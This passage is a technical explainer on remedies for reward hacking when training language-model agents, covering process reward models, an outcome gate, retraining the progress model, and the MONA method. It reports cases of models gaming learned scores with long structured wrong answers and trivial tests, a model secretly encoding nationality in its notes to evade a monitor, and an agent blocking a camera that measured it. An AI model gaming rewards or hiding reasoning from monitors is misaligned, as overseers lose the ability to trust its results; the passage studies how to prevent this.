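
Without the gate, both uses of the PRM did worse than GRPO. When the multiplied score was the only reward, the PRM's ratings rose quickly while the share of correct answers barely changed. The incorrect solutions that the PRM rated highly tended to be long and heavily structured.

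Agrawal and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of about 20 percent for the smaller model and 12 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. These figures average the relative gains on each benchmark, so benchmarks with low starting scores can raise them a lot. The average scores rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points.

They also prove that VeriGate's credits stay the same if gaming shifts or rescales all the sums cᵢⱼ for a problem equally. Raising every step's score by the same amount doesn't meet this condition. If a polished style adds 0.1 to the score of each of ten steps, the sum for the first step rises by 1.0 and the sum for the last by only 0.1. The credits then change, and the model can be rewarded for adding steps.

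When every attempt at a problem fails, only the PRM's scores provide a training signal, so training on such problems shows how much those scores help by themselves. Agrawal and colleagues trained the smaller model only on MATH problems that it still failed completely after a first round of GRPO. It then solved 35.0 percent of a separate test set, compared with 20.0 percent after GRPO on the same problems. The step scores clearly helped, though training on the multiplied score did slightly better, at 36.4 percent.

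The gate requires a verifier for every training problem. Without one, the software can't identify the groups in which every attempt failed, and the PRM would have to score everything, as in the left-hand column of the table. If the verifier is weak and one attempt in a group passes the tests with a broken patch, GRPO reinforces that patch without any input from the PRM.

### Retraining the progress model on new behavior

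A progress model makes its worst mistakes on work unlike its training data, and an agent in training keeps producing such work. One response is to collect the agent's latest attempts, label them correctly and retrain the progress model on them. After enough examples, the rating of 0.9 for neat code that still contains the bug should fall toward its true value of 0.2, and training would stop favoring such endings. The agent may then find another ending that the model overrates, so the labeling has to continue.

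Cheng and colleagues call this kind of alternating training essential but leave it for future work. Agrawal and colleagues also propose improving the policy and the PRM together, but they don't test it. iStar keeps updating its step-reward model on new attempts, but its experiments did not isolate whether the updates prevented gaming. The closest evidence comes from the digit-replacement test by Moya and colleagues, in which fresh audits of the current policy's responses reversed the gaming. However, those audits corrected the policy's updates and did not change the verifier.

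The labels must come from a source that doesn't share the progress model's mistakes. If the same judge that overrated the neat code also labels the new attempts, retraining will reinforce the error.

Gaming can also develop too quickly for reviewers to catch. In the PURE experiment that collapsed within five updates, each update used 512 responses, so the collapse took 2,560. A team that relabeled a sample every hundred updates would have missed it. Relabeling after every update would catch more, but if only 1 percent of attempts contain a new trick, reviewers have to read 100 on average to see it once. Slowing down training gives them more time, but the model also learns more slowly.

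### Approving steps before their consequences are known

In the previous remedies, an agent can still profit from an early step that makes a later score unreliable. For example, it might write an easy test at turn 4 because passing that test will earn a high rating at turn 5. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, since neither step would earn the reward without the other. Their method, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the incentive by training each step only on its own reward:

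choose the action a that maximizes r(s,a) + approval(s,a)

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards from all later steps to an action's own reward. MONA leaves them out and instead has an overseer, either a person or a model, judge how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task. The overseer must not use what actually happened after the action.

Suppose the agent can write a thorough test or an easy one after a botched edit. The thorough test will expose the bug.

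| Test | Approval now | Reward at the next turn | Total in ordinary training | Total in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thorough | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| easy | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training favors the easy test, but with MONA, the reward at the next turn doesn't affect which test the agent learns to write.

Farquhar and colleagues tried a similar case with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model earned a reward for writing valid, correct tests for a programming task, then another for writing code that passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high while its code did badly on better, held-out tests. Training with MONA produced a lower measured reward but code that did much better on the held-out tests. The experimenters ran each method ten times.

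In another setting, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor searched its notes for references to nationality. Ordinary training led the model to secretly encode the nationality in its notes and use it in the final decision, while MONA did not. A third setting was a simple grid in which an agent could block the camera that measured its work. The two language-model settings had only two steps each, so they don't show how well MONA would train an agent over 64 turns.

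MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn from consequences that the overseer failed to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Top players at first thought one of its moves was a blunder, and only later recognized it as brilliant. If an overseer also thought such a move was a blunder, an agent trained with MONA would have no incentive to play it. For this reason, and because today's risks are limited, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems.

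The rule about consequences also excludes many methods of assigning credit. Sampling continuations, training a critic on final results and scoring actions in hindsight all use what happened after a step. If an overseer's approval depends on such outcomes, multi-step hacking can return.

MONA suits some parts of research well. An overseer can approve a quick, reliable experiment before its result is known, because the experiment will be informative either way. The researcher who tests the first of two approaches then gets credit for a sensible test even if the approach fails. An overseer who checks the sample size would give little approval to an underpowered experiment.

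But the agent can still game the approval. For example, it might describe a weak experiment so persuasively that the overseer approves it. Such gaming takes only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that other methods have to deal with it.

### Which remedies survive without a verifier?

One remedy for gaming requires a program that checks every result, so it can't be used without one. Others remain possible if experts can still review a sample of results and judge it reliably.

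| Remedy | What it requires | Use without a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| measuring selection error before training | examples that someone can rank correctly | possible with expert rankings |
| correcting updates with audits | correct verdicts on recent attempts | possible with expert verdicts |
| worst-step credit | a PRM | possible, but gaming occurred in every run with the PRM alone |
| outcome gate | a check on every attempt | impossible |
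| retraining the progress model | fresh, independent labels | possible with continued expert labeling |
| MONA | an overseer who can judge steps in advance | possible within the limits of the overseer's foresight |

Expert review takes a lot of time. If reviewing one research paper takes three hours, auditing 500 takes 1,500 hours. MONA avoids the wait for a finished paper but needs an approval for every step, so one 64-turn attempt needs 64 approvals and a group of eight needs 512. Few teams could pay people to give that many approvals, so most would probably train a model to imitate the overseer. The agent would then have another learned score to game, although it would no longer be rewarded for using one step to set up a later one.
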